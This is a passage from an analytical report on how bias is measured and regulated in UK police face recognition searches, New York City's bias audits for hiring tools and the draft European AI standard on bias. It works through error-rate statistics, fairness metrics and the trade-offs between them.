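| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. The figure for Black people combines a low rate for men with a much higher rate for women. Analysing ethnicity and sex separately would have revealed real gaps but missed the worst one, which affected Black women. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

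At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found a smaller share of Black people (86.9%) than of White people (91.3%) or Asian people (97.9%). Among Black men, it found 83.0%.

A false positive usually harms someone in the database other than the person in the probe image, often someone of the same sex and ethnicity, who may become a suspect. NPL therefore estimated which groups the wrong first candidates would come from if the probe images had the same mix of people as police arrests. White men made up about 69% of those arrests, Asian men 7% and Black women 1%. At a threshold of 0.70, White men were 29% of the wrong first candidates, Asian men 27% and Black women 9%. NPL points out that the mix of people police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does. NPL's database also held equal numbers of each group, which is almost certainly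 not true of the PND.

The test was easier for the software than real police searches are. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the database was about a hundredth the size of the PND. At the same threshold, false positive rates are therefore probably higher in real searches. NPL also did not test whether operators catch the software's mistakes.

### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

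Police chiefs learned of NPL's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. NPCC documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

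That is a large loss of leads, but the two percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive and lowered the rate of correct matches by about 7 percentage points. Police images are worse than the test images, so the real loss of correct matches was probably larger. To measure it, the police would have had to follow up a sample of the leads and count how many pointed to the right person.

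The council's lead for the database said in a statement printed by DESIblitz that the reversal was "made to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". The council also reissued its training and guidance. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is only useful if its users accept racial and gender bias.

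The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The *Summary* puts the chance of finding the right person at the police's setting at "over 99%". In NPL's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below do that well, which suggests that the police use one in this range, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

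The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had also not known about the bias. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had heard of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, reported on how they use these searches. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead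 that needs further checks. In a few cases, officers who relied too heavily on a match took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces.

These findings weaken the Home Office's main defence, which is that two people check every match. The software picks the most similar faces out of millions, so its false matches are lookalikes, and a reviewer who expects the software to be right may well miss the error. The NPCC's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from PND face searches as of November 2025. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

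The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. A second *Summary* (2025) records that NPL tested this algorithm too. It was due to come into use in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, now says forces will get it "from next year".

### What a standard for testing adds

NPL followed ISO/IEC 19795-1 and 19795-2, the general international standards for testing biometric systems, which recognise people from their bodies or behaviour. A newer part of the series, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024), covers differences between demographic groups. It describes how testers assign people to groups, how they estimate the difference in error rates, and what they report, but it does not set a maximum difference.

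The way testers group people can hide differences in error rates. NPL grouped people by self-reported ethnicity, using police categories. Its Asian category combined people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi origin, and NPL published no separate error rates for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. Testers can also group people by country of birth or measured skin tone, which may give different results.

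A standard can also require testers to report how uncertain each rate is. For Black women at a threshold of 0.80, NPL gives a mean of 9.9% and a standard error of 2.6 points. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary if NPL repeated the test with other volunteers. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way:

9.9 ± 1.96 × 2.6 = 9.9 ± 5.1,

or roughly 4.8% to 15.0%. The true rate could be half the published one or half as much again, but even the low end is far above the rate for White women.

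The ratio between the two rates is much less certain. Wilding and Boffey wrote that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women, which matches the published rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. But there were only 82 White women, with about ten searches each, so 0.1% amounts to roughly one false match. A second false match would have halved the ratio to about 50 but hardly changed the gap of nearly 10 percentage points.

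The relevant sample size is the number of people, because searches using ten photographs of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together. The 60 Black women provided nearly 600 searches. Treating those searches as independent would have given a standard error of about 1.2 points, less than half the figure NPL reports, and made the test look much more precise than it was. To narrow the margin of error from 5 points to 1, NPL would have needed about 1,560 Black women.

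Low error rates are even harder to demonstrate. If a tester finds no errors among n people, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. At a threshold of 0.85, the software produced no false positives for the 53 Asian women, but the true rate for that group could still be nearly 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% for each group would require testing about 3,000 people from each, with no errors.

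NPL counts a system as equitable if results don't differ between groups, if the difference isn't statistically significant, or if it has no real consequence for the people concerned. The second condition is easier to meet in a small test, and with ten people in each group almost any system would pass. At a threshold of 0.85, NPL found an error rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, and judged the difference too small to be significant. A better rule would require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie below some limit, which would make it harder for a system to pass with a small sample.

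In December 2025, a government spokesperson said the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". By November 2026, the Home Office was calling it "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". No test of this size could prove the later claim, though a test can support the earlier one.

### How far algorithms differ

NIST has tested face recognition algorithms for years and publishes new results as developers submit more algorithms. Its study of demographic effects, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million images. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Rates of missed matches differed much less. Many algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but some developed in China did not, which suggests that the training data is part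 of the cause.

Some search algorithms in the study, including Idemia's, had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The gaps in the PND's software were therefore avoidable, and a buyer who had compared suppliers on this measure could have found a better algorithm. The police's version was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates it to 2020 and reports that Cognitec had since reached version 5.9, and that NIST's tests showed improvement between the two versions.

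A system that is accurate overall can still have unequal error rates. According to a Federation of American Scientists article cited by CaraComp, the top-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The two groups differ in age, sex and origin, and the ratio doesn't show how high either rate was.

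### How large a gap is acceptable

A pass mark could limit either the ratio between two groups' error rates or the difference between them, and in the PND results these limits favour different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 99 times that for White women. At 0.70 it was only about 5 times as high, but 71.6% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned somebody, against 14.9% for White women. A limit on the ratio would therefore favour 0.70, while a limit on the difference would favour 0.80. Either limit would also need a rule on missed matches, because a system that never returns anyone has no gap between groups.

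Police chiefs treat setting the threshold as an operational decision, weighing bias against the number of suspects they find. Their critics think the police should not make that decision alone. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that forces had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". Bot Mutiny reported that Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called it "alarming" that officers treated matches as evidence. William Webster, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, asked that regulators receive research on bias promptly.

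The ICO has concentrated on process. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) noted that Essex Police had paused live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. The ICO's audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

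The government now plans to put some of this into law. Under the proposals of November 2026, police technologies would have to be independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using a technology. Ministers would consult the watchdog when writing a legally binding code of practice. The Home Office announcement gives no maximum gap between groups and does not say whether forces would have to publish the threshold they use. Without the threshold, an outsider can't tell which row of NPL's results applies to a real search.

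## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish results by sex and race for some of their hiring software. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. The main number employers must measure and publish is the impact ratio, and the law sets no limit on it.

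### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". The statute, as quoted by Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, defines these as software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially" to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law therefore covers a CV tool if the employer interviews everyone it scores above 60, but not if the employer counts the score for 30% and a recruiter's rating for 70%.

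An employer can use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. It doesn't have to offer them another way to apply. The employer pays any fines, which range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, even though most employers rent their tools from vendors.

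### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

The CV tool selected 42% of group A and 30% of group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.42, or 0.71.

US employment guidelines from 1978 set a benchmark for this number, called the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. The CV tool's ratio is below 0.8, but selecting 17 people from group B instead of 15 would raise it to 0.81. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer whose tool falls below 0.8 can argue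 that it measures something the job requires, and a higher ratio doesn't guarantee that the employer would win a lawsuit.

Local Law 144 uses the formula but not the benchmark. DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. In one example in the city's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Under this law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

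Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. As in the test of police face recognition, the ratios for combinations can show differences that don't appear in the separate ratios. Here is an extreme, invented example.

| | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 60 | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 0.67 |
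| Black women | 100 | 60 | 1.00 |

The tool selects half of the men, half of the women, half of the White applicants and half of the Black applicants, so every ratio for sex or race alone is 1.00.

Combined groups can be very small. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

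For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide the effect of the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 52 from the first group and 48 from the second score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 30 people, and 20 of them come from the first group and 10 from the second, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.50.

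### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits in the autumn of 2023 at a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and job listings as an applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

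Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample was also skewed towards professional work.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

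For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The second study had a larger sample, but much of the difference arises because the first figure counts individual ratios and the second counts audits. An audit can contain more than twenty ratios, and it is included in the 53% if even one of them is below 0.8.

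Chance also produces low ratios. Suppose a tool selects people by tossing a coin, and 50 people apply from each of the 14 combined groups. The highest selection rate among the groups will typically be about 62% and the lowest about 38%, a ratio of about 0.6 without any bias. The city doesn't require auditors to publish a margin of error, so readers can't easily tell such a result from a real disadvantage.

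### Why so few audits appeared

Employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them is probably the main reason. Of the 26 employers that completed the survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said it did not apply to them. Two employers can use identical software and correctly give different answers, because the law's definition of a covered tool depends on how much weight each employer gives the score, and applicants can't see that weight.

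Publishing a bad ratio is also legally risky, because federal agencies and rejected applicants can use it as evidence. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish. At the top rate, a single continuing violation of the city's law costs $547,500 a year, and a federal lawsuit can cost much more. In interviews for a related study, several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the Cornell search began, though its reasons are unknown. If employers mostly publish good results, the published ratios make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

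Enforcement gave employers little reason to take the opposite risk. DCWP relied on complaints, and it asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which came out in December 2025. The city's telephone hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

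Missing data makes audits harder to conduct and interpret. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and DCWP forbids auditors from inferring them. In the larger study, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for more people than they included in their analysis.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

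s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the men's rate stayed the same, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the people with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% could be below 0.8.

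Auditors could narrow this range by reporting how many people whose group is unknown were selected by the tool, which the city doesn't require them to report. If the tool selected 25 of the 50, the range in the example would shrink to between 0.72 and 1.12.

### What changed in 2026

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to direct complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, is a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has gained money, staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of Levine's early priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. The basic duties of Local Law 144 remain the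 same.

The federal government is moving to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that the city relied on. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that they conflict with the Civil Rights Act, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House its withdrawal plan for review. Withdrawal would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's guidance, but the Civil Rights Act would still prohibit unjustified adverse impact. Employers that published a low impact ratio would have less to fear from federal regulators, and also less reason to improve it.

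The city's racial categories have a similar problem. Its rule defines them as the ones employers must report to the EEOC each year. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end those reports, and its members voted 2–1 in December to do so, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may now have to write its own list of categories.

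### The case for the law, and the limits of the ratio

Supporters can point out that almost nobody outside the industry had seen figures like these before 2023. Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, valued the law because it made employers account for how their systems treat real job seekers. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it pushes employers to measure outcomes and ask whether they need the tools at all. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools even without enforcement. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the law doesn't require impact ratios for the human recruiters who take over.

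There is also a reasonable case for leaving out a pass mark. A low ratio can come from chance or from a real difference in qualifications, and a tool would fail a fixed limit in either case.

A high ratio doesn't show that a tool is good at choosing employees. A tool that scored a large pool of applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every sizeable group. This matters in practice because the rule lets auditors use test data when real data is too scarce, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose scores came from a random number generator. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to check this.

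The ratio can also rank tools in the wrong order. The CV tool had a ratio of 0.71 when it treated suitable applicants in group B much worse than those in group A, but only 0.62 in the version of the example with equal error rates. The calculation also leaves out age and disability.

### What a standard would need to add

By definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city lets the auditor or a standards body decide what access to the tool an audit needs, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A standard could settle much of this. It could require auditors to use the employer's real cut-off, give a margin of error, show how missing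 data could affect the results and report separately whether the scores predict job performance.

Better calculations would not make employers publish their audits. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and collecting all audits in one public place. Employers that use no such system could also file a short statement saying so, which would distinguish them from employers that failed to publish an audit. Legislators would still have to decide what happens after a bad result. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, because under the present law an employer that finds a problem and publishes it takes on a legal risk that a competitor can avoid by publishing nothing.

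## The draft European standard on bias

New York's law prescribes one calculation for every hiring tool and sets no limit on the result. The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, would let providers choose the calculation but require them to commit to a limit before testing. CEN-CENELEC opened the draft for public comment in October 2026. The standard is meant to support Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and reduce it but does not specify how to measure it.

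The Act doesn't define fairness either. Davis and Schwemer find that the Act mentions fairness in its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, but never requires it (paper abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026). The European Parliament proposed a fairness principle, but lawmakers dropped it from the final text. Davis and Schwemer expect that any practical meaning fairness gains under the Act will probably come from harmonised standards or related duties such as non-discrimination.

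Anyone in a country with a CEN-CENELEC member can comment on a draft, even without belonging to the national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The German standards body DIN gives a short summary of the draft on its project page, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), but refers readers to a publisher to order the text. The fullest public account of the requirements is Napolitano's opinion article, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026). People who haven't obtained the draft have to rely on descriptions like Napolitano's, which leave out the exact wording.

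### What a provider would have to do

The draft standard covers assessing and treating bias in any data used to build or test a system, and bias that comes from design choices in the algorithm, according to the scope statement on DIN's page. This includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their ...", so a provider's description of what the system is for helps determine which differences count as a problem.

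The provider first identifies the groups at risk, using Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as a starting point. That article prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, disability, age, sexual orientation, property and birth, and the words "such as" leave the list open. The list is much longer than New York's, so a provider would also have to consider groups such as older and disabled applicants.

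Napolitano reports that, for each risk, the provider must then choose a metric, justify the choice and set its error tolerances before it runs the tests. It records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. The provider of the CV tool might write that women with career gaps are at risk of wrongful rejection, that it will compare the false negative rates of women and men, and that it will accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points.

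The order matters because a provider that sees the results first can choose a tolerance just above the gap it found, or calculate several metrics and report the one that looks best. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason.

The draft also requires the provider to show that a system is acceptable. As with face recognition, finding no significant difference between groups proves little if the sample is small. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable men and 22% of suitable women in a test, and the provider tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points. The table shows the rough 95% interval for the true gap.

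| Suited people tested | Measured gap | Interval for the true gap | "No significant difference"? | Shown to be within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of each sex | 2 points | −6 to 10 points | Yes | No |
| 2,000 of each sex | 2 points | −0.5 to 4.5 points | Yes | Yes |

The tool would pass in both cases under a rule that requires only a finding of no significant difference. If the provider must show that the gap is within its tolerance, only the larger test is sufficient. The public descriptions do not specify which statistical method, if any, the draft prescribes.

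The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends that they test real-world outcomes. For the CV tool, the data would be the old applications, the output would be the scores, and the outcomes would be who gets an interview and who gets the job. Outcomes also depend on what recruiters do with the scores. The employer has that information and the provider often doesn't, which is a practical reason to treat outcomes differently. But a provider that doesn't test outcomes would not notice if recruiters overruled the tool mainly when it favoured older applicants.

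Of the four kinds of requirement, the draft contains a process, some testing and a record, but it lets the provider set its own pass mark. It is still more specific than the committee's two earlier texts on bias, a technical report on data quality and the specification TS 12791 on treating unwanted bias. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, point out that both texts avoid taking a position on what bias is and how best to mitigate it.

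The consultation on the quality management standard, EN 18286, closed at the beginning of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The Commission cited that standard in October. If the bias standard takes as long to go from consultation to citation, the Commission could cite it in the autumn of 2027, only weeks before the rules for hiring and credit systems start to apply on 2 December.

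### Four definitions of fair treatment

To show what choosing a metric involves, Napolitano imagines a hiring tool that screens the CVs of 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A 50 are qualified and in group B 20 are, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%. Suppose the tool selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants from group A, and 16 qualified and 4 unqualified applicants from group B.

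| Fairness metric | What must be equal between the groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants whom the tool selects | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Equal opportunity | Share of suited applicants whom it selects | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Predictive equality | Share of unsuited applicants whom it selects (the false positive rate) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
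| Predictive parity | Share of selected applicants who are suited | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The tool is fair by two of these definitions and unfair by the other two. New York's impact ratio, which measures demographic parity, would be 0.4 here, far below the four-fifths benchmark, but a provider that chose equal opportunity could report a gap of zero.

The metrics protect different people. Equal opportunity matters most to a suited applicant, who wants the same chance of an interview as a suited applicant from the other group. Predictive parity matters to employers, who want recommendations to be equally reliable for every applicant. Predictive equality matters most when a false positive does harm, as in a police face search. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, and in this example an unsuited applicant from group A is four times as likely to get one.

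Demographic parity is the only one of the four that doesn't require the tester to know who is suited, which is an advantage when the record of suitability is biased. If employers wrongly turned away half the good applicants from group B and the provider treats "was hired" as "was suited", the tool's measured error rates can be equal even though it repeats the employers' mistakes.

But demographic parity can disadvantage suited people in the group with the higher base rate. If the tool selects 30 people from each group and ranks everyone perfectly, it rejects 20 of the 50 suited people in group A and none of the 20 in group B. It also selects 10 unsuited people from group B.

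### Why no tool can satisfy them all

The draft itself acknowledges that a provider can't optimise every metric at once. The reason is a short piece of algebra that Alexandra Chouldechova published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate, and p is the base rate, the share of a group that is suited. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are suited. Predictive parity requires PPV to be equal between groups.

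The formula comes from counting false positives in a group of N people. Of these, pN are suited, and the tool selects pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every suited person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV) / PPV unsuited ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N unsuited people gives the false positive rate.

Now suppose a provider wants a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, which satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity. The base rates determine the rest:

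group A: 0.5 / 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

group B: 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

The false positive rates have to be 20% and 5%, whatever algorithm the provider uses. The provider could raise group B's rate to 20% by having the system select 16 unsuited people instead of 4, while still selecting 16 suited ones. But then only half of the people the system recommends from group B would be suited, compared with 80% in group A, and recruiters would have good reason to trust its recommendations less for group B.

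Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. The figures were close on that measure, as 63% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk reoffended, compared with 59% of the White defendants. Because the recorded base rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, the tool could not have had both equal error rates and equal reliability.

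Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required three things. The scores should be calibrated, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be suited in each group. The average score of suited people, y, should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unsuited people, x. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so that

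p = p × y + (1 − p) × x.

With a base rate of 50%, this means x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 20%, it means x = (1 − y) / 4. Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the scores predict perfectly.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. In Chouldechova's formula, it also disappears if the PPV is 1, because a tool that never selects an unsuited person has a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it misses some suited people. The formula also allows an exception for a tool that never selects anybody suited, but such a tool is useless. Adding demographic parity makes the conditions stricter. If the base rates differ, a tool with equal error rates can select the same share of each group only if it selects suited and unsuited people at the same rate, which is no better than chance.

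These results all concern exact equality, but the draft calls for tolerances, and an accurate tool can come close to satisfying several metrics. If PPV rises to 0.95 and FNR falls to 0.05, the false positive rates in the example become 5% and 1.25%, and the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to less than 4. A provider with a tolerance of 5 points could then meet equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity together. The tool's selection rates would still differ about as much as before, because they would follow the base rates.

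### Testing for bias with sensitive data

All four metrics require the provider to know which group each person belongs to. EU data protection law doesn't treat sex and age as sensitive data, so a provider can usually test for differences between men and women without special permission. But it restricts data on many of the other grounds in Article 21 of the Charter, such as religion and sexual orientation, and providers tend to know least about those groups.

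The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limited the exception in Article 10(5) to providers of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendment put the exception in a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. It still applies only when synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

The extension to deployers matters because an employer can test how the CV tool treats its own applicants, who may differ from those in the provider's data. The employer also has the outcomes that the provider lacks. However, an organisation that uses the exception can't share the data with other parties, so the employer probably can't pass its applicants' ethnic origin to the provider. It could still tell the provider the error rates it finds.

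A test can need more data than the provider has. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of applicants and 20% of its members are suited to the job. If the measured gap between this group's false negative rate and everyone else's is 2 percentage points, the provider needs about 750 suited people from the minority to show that the true gap is within 5 points. That takes roughly 190,000 applicants, all of whom would have to state their ethnic origin or religion. The provider of the CV tool has only 100,000 applications, so it would have to recruit volunteers from the minority, set a wider tolerance or admit that it can't show the system to be acceptable for that group.

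Guessing people's groups from their names or addresses doesn't solve this. Suppose the false negative rates are 10% in group A and 40% in group B, the groups have equal numbers of suited people, and the guess is right for 80% of each group. Of the suited people labelled A, 80% belong to A and 20% to B, so their measured rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16%. The rate for those labelled B is 34%. The measured gap is therefore 18 points when the true gap is 30, so a provider that guesses will tend to find its system fairer than it is. The guesses can also count as sensitive data.

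Civil liberties groups have reason to worry about a rule that encourages companies to record who is disabled or gay. Without this information, though, nobody can measure how a tool treats those people. Allowing such records only as a last resort is a compromise, but its effect depends on how readily authorities accept a provider's statement that synthetic data wouldn't be enough. Synthetic data reproduces the patterns its maker knew about, so it is a poor way to discover an unknown bias.

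### Can providers be trusted to choose?

Napolitano mainly objects that companies would still decide what "fair" means. The CV tool's provider could choose equal opportunity, set the tolerance at 15 points and call this a sensible balance with accuracy. The draft would require the provider to explain these choices, but an explanation is easy to write. The scope statement adds to the worry because it refers to bias that the provider and deployer don't want.

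The draft has good reason to leave the choice of metric to the provider, because no one metric suits every system. A rule that works for hiring, where wrongful rejection is the main harm, would work poorly for police searches. The provider also has to make its choice in writing and in advance, so an inspector can compare its tolerance with those of its competitors and ask, for example, why it accepts a gap of 15 points when others manage 3.

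The European Commission may object to this much discretion as well. It told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that it will review the AI standards against a checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A tolerance that each provider sets for itself seems unlikely to meet those criteria unless the final text limits the range or specifies what a valid justification must contain.

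Most providers will also check their own work, because most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act don't need an outside assessment before release. For face recognition, Article 43 requires an outside assessment unless the provider follows harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Once all the relevant standards exist, a provider can avoid that assessment by following them.

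Napolitano adds that providers can declare that a system listed in Annex III isn't high-risk. This option is limited for hiring tools, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, as CV-scoring software does.

Self-assessment isn't necessarily worse than an audit. New York requires independent auditors, yet few results have been published. European authorities can demand the technical documentation, including the bias profile, and fine a provider whose system breaks the rules. Much depends on whether the authorities have staff who can read a bias profile critically, especially when the presumption of conformity puts the burden of proof on the authorities.

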